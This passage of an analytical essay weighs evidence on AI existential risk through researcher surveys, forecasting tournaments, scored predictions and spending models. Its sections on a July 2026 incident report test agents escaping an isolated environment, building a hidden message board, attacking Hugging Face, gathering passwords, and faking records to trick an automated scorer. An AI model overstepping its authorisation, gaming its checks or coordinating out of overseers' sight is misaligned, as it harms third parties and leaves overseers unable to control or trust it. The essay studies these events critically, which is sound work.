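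Researchers can also take a danger seriously without ranking it first. Eighty-three per cent of those surveyed thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. They were evenly split over whether faster or slower progress would make them more optimistic, with 34 per cent on each side. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. Opinion may have shifted after the events of the summer, but the results are not quite comparable because the earlier question was about optimism, not support for a slowdown.

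### The nine in ten who did not reply

About 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, and about 10 per cent in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unworried researchers had ignored the invitation.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered everyone payment. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject still gave a median of 5 per cent, and they are unlikely to have taken part to spread alarm. One known bias lowered the survey's estimates, because researchers educated in Asia gave higher estimates but replied less often.

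These are good reasons to doubt that campaigners produced the result, but we still don't know what the majority who didn't respond think. If people who ignored the 2024 survey were half as likely as respondents (an invented figure) to put the risk at 10 per cent or more, the true share would be about 28 per cent instead of 51. The median would be lower, but more than a quarter of the field would still be seriously worried.

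The survey's sampling method also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because they publish less than they used to. And the people who know the most about AI are not necessarily good at forecasting. In 2024, AI Impacts asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2042, but for the automation of every *occupation* it was a 50% chance by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is hard to explain unless the respondents read something more into one of the questions.

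### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience to estimate the risk before and after the talk. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band before the talk, ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023, and in the 60 to 80 per cent band afterwards.

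Some of the difference came from the question, which required people to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents also had to choose among seven bands, one labelled as roughly a coin flip, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. But the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, which probably mattered a lot. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 per cent agreed with the same sentence.

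Differences in who turns up can produce a result like this. If one person in ten in a town thinks AI will probably destroy humanity, and those people are nine times as likely as everyone else to attend a lecture about it, they will make up half the audience.

Of the 35 people who changed their answers during the evening, 29 raised their estimates, and the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among those who had heard little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something, or they may have deferred to the speaker, who was also one of the study's two authors. Kestin put counterarguments to him, but an hour with one advocate informs an audience less well than hearing from both sides.

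Interviews published that autumn have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed current and former employees of AI companies, one of whom put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative.

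### A tournament for forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, recruits forecasters partly for their record of accurate predictions. Its staff include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments identified "superforecasters", ordinary people who predict world events unusually well. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts, argued in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning.

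The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Both groups thought an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity was more likely, with median estimates of about 2 per cent among superforecasters and 12 per cent among experts.

The AI experts' 3 per cent is lower than the AI Impacts medians partly because the experts were forecasting a narrower event. They estimated the chance of human extinction by a set date, whereas the AI Impacts survey also included a permanent loss of human power. The experts had also spent months reading opposing arguments, while the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts answered a short questionnaire.

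The same project found that wording can drastically change people's estimates. The institute asked one group of college graduates about existential risk from AI in the ordinary way, and another after giving them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. The second group's answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and her colleagues acknowledge that something similar could affect AI researchers, though their training should reduce it. AI Impacts adds that someone who means one in a million would be more likely to type 0 or 1 per cent than 5. That is a fair defence of the researchers' answers, but not of polls in which members of the public give percentages for extinction.

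### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025 the institute could score some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent.

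It is tempting to conclude that the superforecasters must be wrong about extinction as well. But they had not based their low figure on a belief that AI would stall. They gave about a 75 per cent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI existed. If all of the 0.38 per cent depends on AGI arriving, the risk once it does arrive is:

0.38% ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.5%

So even if the superforecasters were certain that AGI would arrive this century, their estimate would rise only to about 0.5 per cent. To reach the experts' 3 per cent, they would also have to think catastrophe six times as likely once AGI existed. Faster progress could justify part of that increase, since it leaves less time to make the systems safe. It could also mean that the superforecasters misunderstood AI in ways that affect both their forecast of when AGI will arrive and their view of how dangerous it would be. Their mistakes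 are therefore a reason to raise their figure, though no one can say by how much.

The experts were about as accurate as the other group across all the resolved questions, including those on climate and disease. The people who forecast well in the short term also disagreed about the long-term danger, so a reader can't settle the dispute by following the best scorers.

A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities accurately. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.4 per cent chance, another gives each a 3 per cent chance, and none of the disasters happens. If the first forecaster is right, the chance of that outcome is 0.996<sup>100</sup>, or 67 per cent; if the second is right, it is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 per cent. A hundred cases would therefore distinguish between the two forecasters quite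 well, but there is no such series of cases for human extinction.

### What the two camps disagree about

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why intelligent people who had heard the same arguments still disagreed so much about AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them read, talk and make forecasts together for eight weeks. Neither group moved far. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

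The two sides agreed on more than those figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important work by 2100. So they agreed on something close to the capability premise of Joseph Carlsmith's argument and disagreed about his later premises. The sceptics also gave about a 30 per cent chance that AI would lead to extinction or some other drastic decline in humanity's condition within a thousand years, not far below the worriers' 40 per cent. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to respond.

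The institute then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's minds. The best near-term crux it found was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the camps by only about one percentage point. The rest of the disagreement came from general outlook. Sceptics gave more weight to how rarely the world changes abruptly, while worriers thought that a new kind of intelligence made the past a poor guide. Eight weeks of discussion did not resolve this disagreement, which is another instance of the reference class problem.

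### The panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, company leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters, so it can score their forecasts as events unfold. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would outdo strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected AGI later than the experts did, so they seem to have responded to the evidence, at least on timing.

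Panel members still disagree widely about particular achievements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 question about whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. The same paper warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

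The institute also misreported one of the panel's results as a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains that the experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23 per cent if she expected 23 per cent of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

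### Combining estimates that differ

A reader with two estimates and no reason to prefer either might average them. For the tournament's two groups, that gives:

(0.38% + 3%) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.7%

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is odds of about 1 to 262, and the experts' 3 per cent is about 1 to 32:

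√(262 × 32.3) ≈ 92

Odds of 1 to 92 are a probability of about 1.1 per cent. The two methods' results differ more when the estimates are further apart. For the sceptics and worriers of 2023, the plain average is about 10 per cent, and the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to 1.7 per cent.

The plain average is correct if one thinks that one of the two figures is exactly right and that each is equally likely to be that one. When one figure is much smaller than the other, the average is about half the larger one, so a sceptic who changes his estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million hardly affects it. The geometric mean treats each figure as equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor, but a single answer of zero makes the result zero. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* uses it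 to combine forecasts of dates, though it also calls the plain average reasonable.

No formula can correct a mistake that everyone shares. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the AI Impacts question. The 10% figure matches the human median, but the answers are not 241 independent pieces of evidence, because the models learned from human writing that presumably included the earlier surveys.

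### Whether a p(doom) means anything

Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that a percentage only makes a guess seem mathematical. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. Even Geoffrey Hinton partly agrees. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it," but added that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable.

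People can detect some errors in a p(doom), even though, unlike a mortality rate, it doesn't measure anything in the world. Someone who gives a higher probability to losing control of AI than to an AI catastrophe of any kind has made a mistake, whatever happens later. Forecasts about intermediate steps can also prove wrong. Readers can use these checks to spot a careless forecaster, but not to determine whether 2 per cent is closer to the truth than 6.

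Grace's main reply is that declining to guess is not an alternative, because every policy is already a bet on the future. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure costs $1 billion and would remove one hundredth of the risk of a catastrophe, which a government values at a loss of $100 trillion. The measure is worth:

*p* × 0.01 × $100 trillion = *p* × $1 trillion

This equals the cost when *p* is 0.1 per cent. A minister who accepts the other figures may say that nobody can know the risk, but she acts as if it were below 0.1 per cent if she refuses to pay, and above 0.1 per cent if she approves the measure.

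The reply shows less than its supporters sometimes claim. A decision shows only whether someone puts the risk above or below a threshold, and that threshold depends on the measure's cost and effectiveness. The minister may also have refused because she doubts that the measure would reduce the risk. But to make this decision she only has to judge whether the risk is above or below 0.1 per cent, not whether it is 2 per cent or 6, and even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is above that threshold.

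## Check both sides' predictions against what AI systems have done

Both sides have predicted what AI systems would do as they developed, and enough years have passed to check some of those predictions. This is useful because nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it.

A reader can mark a prediction by finding its date, working out what each side expected, and asking which view made the actual outcome more probable. The likelihood ratio is the probability one view gave the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it, so it depends on which views the reader compares. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 2016 a worrier gave an 80 per cent chance that within ten years AI agents would break into another company's computers without orders, and a doubter gave 20 per cent. When it happens, the ratio is 4 in favour of the worrier's view of how such systems behave.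 That doesn't justify multiplying the odds of catastrophe by 4, because many people who expect no catastrophe also think that AI agents are unreliable and AI companies careless, and the break-in would not surprise them. If it was 80 per cent likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 60 per cent likely in a world that isn't, the ratio is only about 1.3, and a 5 per cent estimate of catastrophe rises to about 6.6 per cent.

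The test goes wrong if people take one side's predictions from its opponents. For example, Cegłowski illustrated the worriers' scenario with a robot that spends a weekend making itself funnier until everyone who talks to it dies laughing. He admits this is a caricature.

### What the doubters expected

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He gave no date, so the remark is hard to test, but it implies that there was nothing useful to do yet. By the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI was delaying the training of its best models while it worked out why some had acted outside their instructions. Ng's defenders can reply that anyone who started work in 2015 would have studied the wrong kind of system. Much of MIRI's theoretical work from those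 years has found little use with language models.

Cegłowski made a more technical prediction on Idle Words in October 2016. He said that a trained network offers "no place to recursively tweak" it, and that recent breakthroughs depended on large collections of data rather than radical advances in algorithms. Within eight months, eight Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper that Singal credits with the field's sudden acceleration. Cegłowski was still half right, since the new design mattered largely because it let companies train on far more data. His claim about recursive tweaking has held up too, as nobody has reported a network that makes itself smarter over a weekend by adjusting its own connections. But AI systems can improve AI without modifying themselves, because they now write code and run experiments for the engineers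 who train their successors.

Pinker's record is worse. Alexander cites Pinker's doubts from 2019, 2022 and 2023. The 2022 argument was partly about GPT-3's trouble with sums such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to get these right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 got them right the following year. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". The quote probably comes from an interview about ChatGPT dated 14 February on Steven Pinker's website (2023), a month before OpenAI released GPT-4.

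Whether AI has improved exponentially depends on the measure. The length of the tasks that AI systems can finish has doubled every few months, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Alexander cites, have risen roughly linearly since 2024. Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the quotations, but according to IT之家, Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

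In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls that Pinker and three others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. One of the three, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, was also terrified of what such systems might become, so a person can have a low opinion of current AI and still fear future systems.

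The newest prediction dates from late 2025, when Newport sided with critics who say that progress is stalling well short of superintelligence. He wrote in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations. Progress did not stall, and less than a year later he mentioned in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that millions of software developers used AI agents every day "with minimal issues". According to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*, OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026, though it warned that results without a formal check could contain errors.

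Newport also says superintelligence, if possible at all, is many innovations away. That claim is still open. He compares people who plan for superintelligence to someone who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone can clone one. A safety researcher who shares his doubts about language models replied under the post that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, people should certainly be giving talks about fences.

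### What the worriers expected

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the worriers' forecasts have been "nearly without exception, wrong". This is too sweeping, but it fits one of their most familiar images, the genie that grants wishes too literally. Simple systems do behave like that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that steered a boat in circles, collecting the same targets, and never finished the race. Language models, however, usually understand what people mean. During the July break-in, one agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead anyway.

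Some worriers had expected this. *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, argued that a system could understand its makers' wishes perfectly and still pursue something else. The popular version of the prediction has mostly failed, but this careful version has some support.

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that one small team might build a system that improved itself and quickly overtook the rest of the world. This idea has done badly. The most capable systems have come from some of the world's richest companies, which released a series of weaker ones first. Alexander, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, remembers critics who said that AI would become powerful only if someone could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then obtained it by ordinary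 means, which counts against the critics but also against Yudkowsky's idea of a small team. Yudkowsky can fairly say that the takeoff itself has not been tested, because no AI system yet improves itself without people.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has AI assistants speeding up research at a leading company by half in early 2026, and AI overtaking the best human programmers by March 2027. Its authors later checked their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, AI would take 35 months from publication to overtake the best programmers, rather than 23, and would do so around March 2028. This estimate assumes a steady pace, whereas the scenario depends on acceleration. Even so, if AI reaches that level a year late, the scenario will have been much more accurate than a forecast that progress would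 stall.

The best prediction from people worried about superintelligence was that AI systems would pursue a goal beyond the limits of their instructions and gather resources along the way. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this prediction in 2008, when no AI system could do much of this. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents set aside their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

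Omohundro also expected such systems to protect themselves, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some of the agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Believers in instrumental convergence can explain this, since a system that values survival only as a means will give it up when that serves the goal better. But they could have explained self-protection even more easily, and because their theory fits both outcomes, each is weaker evidence for it.

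| Prediction | What the other side expected | Mark in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2015: no more urgent than overpopulation on Mars | Work on control should start early | Miss on urgency; undated on evil machines |
| Cegłowski, 2016: trained networks offer nothing to improve recursively | AI will improve AI | Hit as worded; undecided on self-improvement by other routes |
| Pinker, 2019–2023: language models will not become much more capable | Larger models will keep improving | Miss |
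| Newport, 2025: progress is stalling | Progress will continue or speed up | Miss on stalling; undecided on superintelligence |
| Worriers: machines will take orders literally | A clever machine will understand what people mean | Mostly a miss |
| Worriers: a small project will suddenly take off | Progress will be gradual and spread across many organisations | Miss on the small project; undecided on suddenness |
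| *AI 2027*: superhuman programmers by March 2027 | Decades, or never | Behind schedule; not yet due |
| Worriers: systems will pursue goals beyond their instructions | Machines will do what people build them to do | Hit |

The doubters were mostly wrong about how capable AI would become, while the worriers were mostly wrong about how it would gain those capabilities. Nearly all the doubters' errors came from underestimating what larger models could do, so they don't count as independent errors. Both groups in the 2022 forecasting tournament made the same mistake. The record therefore supports Carlsmith's capability premise much more than his takeover premise.

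### What the July break-in showed

In 2016 Cegłowski compared AI risk to string theory, because nobody could test it experimentally with the technology of the time. Such tests are now possible. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, in an environment it had meant to isolate. The agents found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. About 1,200 used this unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

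OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. The investigators found that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Most already had an answer they had got by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents did not improve their scores by breaking into another company.

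They had also been working on problems that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI says similar cheating had become more common during an earlier training run that rewarded it.

The incident shows that AI systems can knowingly go beyond their authority, work together to do it, and cause real damage to strangers. The agents were also persistent. When OpenAI's engineers wiped out an earlier message board in early July, without realising its significance, the agents built another within days.

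It doesn't show a drive to disempower people. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. It also doesn't show that they could have kept power. They operated for weeks largely because OpenAI did not understand what was happening, and OpenAI began shutting down the runs on the day a security alert led to an investigation. Nobody has seen such agents hold out against people who were trying to remove them.

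The evidence on motive also has gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until the 19th. Early accounts also contained errors. Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident* repeated a rumour that the culprit was GPT-6. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later attributed most of the activity to an internal research model and said that its GPT-6 Astra model was not involved.

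METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on two scales that help separate these questions. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection. The July agents would score very high on overreach. Their deceptiveness is harder to judge, because they faked records to get past an automatic scorer but seldom seemed to be trying to fool a person. That distinction is reassuring only if it lasts, since a system that learns to fool a scorer may use the same skill on its supervisors.

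### Evidence beyond one incident

By the time of the attack, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against people's intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. More than one company therefore has this problem, though the companies train their models in similar ways and may have made similar mistakes.

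The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Nobody had asked for the attack, but the targets were not real, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that the public version has. The figures also count only completed attacks, so they depend on skill as well as willingness, and a weaker model might try just as often but fail. Still, they show that the newer model was not safer by default, as it should have been if AI systems overreached only because they weren't smart enough.

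### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, citing the July attack and the possibility that AI would soon improve itself without human help, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. Newport calls recursive self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch" that lets people skip the question of how anyone would build a superintelligence.

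In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. These findings show that AI can take over a growing share of the work, but that this had not yet produced anything like an intelligence explosion.

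The two findings fit together. Suppose that research consists of steps done one after another, and that AI completes a share *s* of them instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 26 per cent, the factor is about 1.35, so even instant work by Claude would not have doubled the pace. Doubling it requires a share of 50 per cent. At 90 per cent, research goes ten times as fast, and at 95 per cent, twenty times. A modest speed-up now is therefore weak evidence that a large one will never come. Sceptics can also point out that, by the same formula, research can never go more than ten times as fast if a tenth of the work consists of experiments that no amount of intelligence can shorten.

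### Ordinary carelessness, or a warning

Newport sees the July attack as negligence. He argues that OpenAI took a common technology, removed its restrictions and let it loose, like a company that sends experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on like this. The facts support much of this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) identifies gaps in its monitoring and governance. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards for its test. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

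The worriers answer that weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they used the opening. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The agents' lack of malice doesn't reassure the worriers, because their argument never assumed malice. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls this the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI so badly that the AI's actions would have been a serious felony if a human had taken them. A more capable system might leave fewer traces, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this incident may be the last warning shot anyone gets.

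Both sides can also use carelessness as evidence. Cegłowski argued in 2016 that people can't build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing flawless values into a machine that keeps redesigning itself. This is one of the worriers' best arguments, though he meant it as an objection to their scenario. If companies are as negligent as Newport says, people should be less confident that those companies will contain a more dangerous system.

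It is also easy to call an event ordinary after it has happened. Platformer quotes Mowshowitz as saying that if someone had posted the July attack as a story on a Rationalist website, readers would have dismissed it as "too on the nose". Doubters who now say that such failures were always to be expected should be able to point to where they predicted them. Some can, because warnings about badly supervised software are old, but not those who expected machines simply to follow orders.

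### Observations that should move each side

If poor engineering caused these incidents, they should become rarer as companies tighten their controls and correct their training, whereas misalignment should keep causing new forms of overreach after each fix.

The first result was mixed. In late September, as Singal mentions, OpenAI announced that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. Reuters reported that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Two months of repairs had therefore not solved the problem, which supports Carlsmith's difficulty premise. But OpenAI also found the fault and withheld the model, and that kind of containment is evidence against takeover.

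Doubters should become more worried if agents overstep during ordinary paid work, with every safeguard switched on and no test to cheat. They should worry much more if agents keep control of computers or money for weeks while people who know about the agents try to take it back, which would be the first direct evidence about takeover. If the pace of research doubled and stayed doubled as AI led a larger share of the work, that would also undermine the claim that self-improvement is only a story.

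People who worry about superintelligence should worry less if overreach falls from one model to the next while capability rises, provided that outsiders measure it and include unfamiliar tasks. METR wants independent investigators to find out whether misbehaviour comes from particular training runs and whether the developer's remedy removes the cause. If they traced most of it to a few training mistakes, and it disappeared once engineers corrected them, the difficulty premise would look much weaker. The pace of research offers a check on predictions about self-improvement. If AI came to lead 80 per cent of a company's research, the simple formula allows for a speed-up of up to fivefold. If the pace barely changed, the remaining 20 per cent would probably contain a bottleneck that more capable AI could not easily remove.

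## Decide how much attention the risk deserves

Governments and donors have to set their budgets before all of these results are in. They also have to choose between dangers, and a threat can be genuine without being the top priority. Large asteroids hit the Earth, but a health minister would be wrong to cancel vaccinations to buy telescopes.

### Four ways of ranking dangers

The simplest rule is to rank dangers by expected harm, which is the harm a disaster would do multiplied by its probability. Insurers and most economists who study catastrophes work this way. Under this rule, an unlikely disaster can outrank a common misfortune if it would do enough harm.

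Effective altruists usually ask how much good the next dollar would do. They look at a problem's importance, its tractability (how easily people can make progress on it) and its neglectedness (how little others are spending on it), and multiply the three:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

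The brackets stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. A huge problem can rank low if nobody knows what to do about it, or if it already has plenty of funding.

The precautionary principle doesn't require an estimate of probability. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. The European Environment Agency defends the principle with cases such as damage to the ozone layer. Cass Sunstein objects that it often forbids every option. For example, a government risks serious harm whether it bans a new medicine or approves it.

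Others start from rights. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. The group wants governments to deal first with harms that people can document now, especially where a company or an official has power over the victims. It argues that benefits to other people cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

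These rules can lead to opposite conclusions. Dutch tax officials used an automated system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. Some families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. This case would rank very low by expected deaths but near the top by violations of rights, because the harm was certain and the victims had little power to stop it.

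*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) also puts present harms first, but on the grounds that none of the conditions for an intelligence explosion has appeared. It argues that governments should focus on job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power until someone produces concrete, replicable evidence of the necessary abilities and failures. That was a reasonable standard in December 2025. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided some evidence of such failures.

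### Eighty million expected deaths

A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Comparing that with 80 million expected deaths depends on the period the 1 per cent risk covers, which isn't specified. If it covers the next ten years, the expected deaths come to 8 million a year, about 13 times as many as malaria causes. If it covers a century, they come to 800,000 a year, only a third more than malaria.

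The average also describes an outcome that will never happen, because in this example AI kills either everyone or nobody. Malaria, by contrast, will certainly kill children this year. Ranking dangers by expected harm ignores this difference, which matters to someone who gives priority to harms that are certain.

The size of a problem also doesn't tell a donor where to send money. Charity evaluators estimate that malaria nets and medicines save a life for roughly $5,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra $5 million spent on AI safety would remove one ten-thousandth of the 1 per cent risk. That would prevent 8,000 expected deaths at $625 each, making AI safety the better use of the money. If it removed only one hundred-thousandth of the risk, the cost would rise to $6,250 per death prevented, and the nets would be better. Nobody knows the true figure to within a factor of ten, so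 two donors who agree about the probability can still reasonably disagree about where to give.

### What a society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much a society should spend if it cares only about people already alive. He assumes that companies will build advanced AI and that the danger comes once, about ten years from now.

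American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head (about $85,000).

People shouldn't spend that much unless the money works. Jones's rule is to keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. If *s* is the share of income that goes on safety, the rule becomes:

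*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is $10 million divided by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. If effectiveness is a cautious 0.01 and the risk is 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent. A society should therefore spend nearly 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk.

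Effectiveness changes as spending grows, because people use the best ideas first. In his fuller model, Jones assumes that no amount of money can remove half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the rest. He also lowers the value of life to about 120 years of consumption, since people will be ten years older when the danger comes. The removable half of a 1 per cent risk is then worth 0.005 × 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. A rough formula for the best yearly share subtracts an allowance for how poorly the money works:

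0.6 − 1 / (0.5 × 10) = 0.4

The 0.5 is the part of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate, and the 10 is the number of years. The rough formula fails for shares of output as large as 40 per cent, and the exact answer is 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. This spending would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

The table shows results for different levels of risk and effectiveness. Jones gives the results for a 1 per cent risk and most of those in the middle column. The rest come from solving his equation with his other assumptions unchanged.

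| Risk over ten years | A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | Removes 50% | Removes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| 1% | 7.2% | 15.8% | 12.5% |
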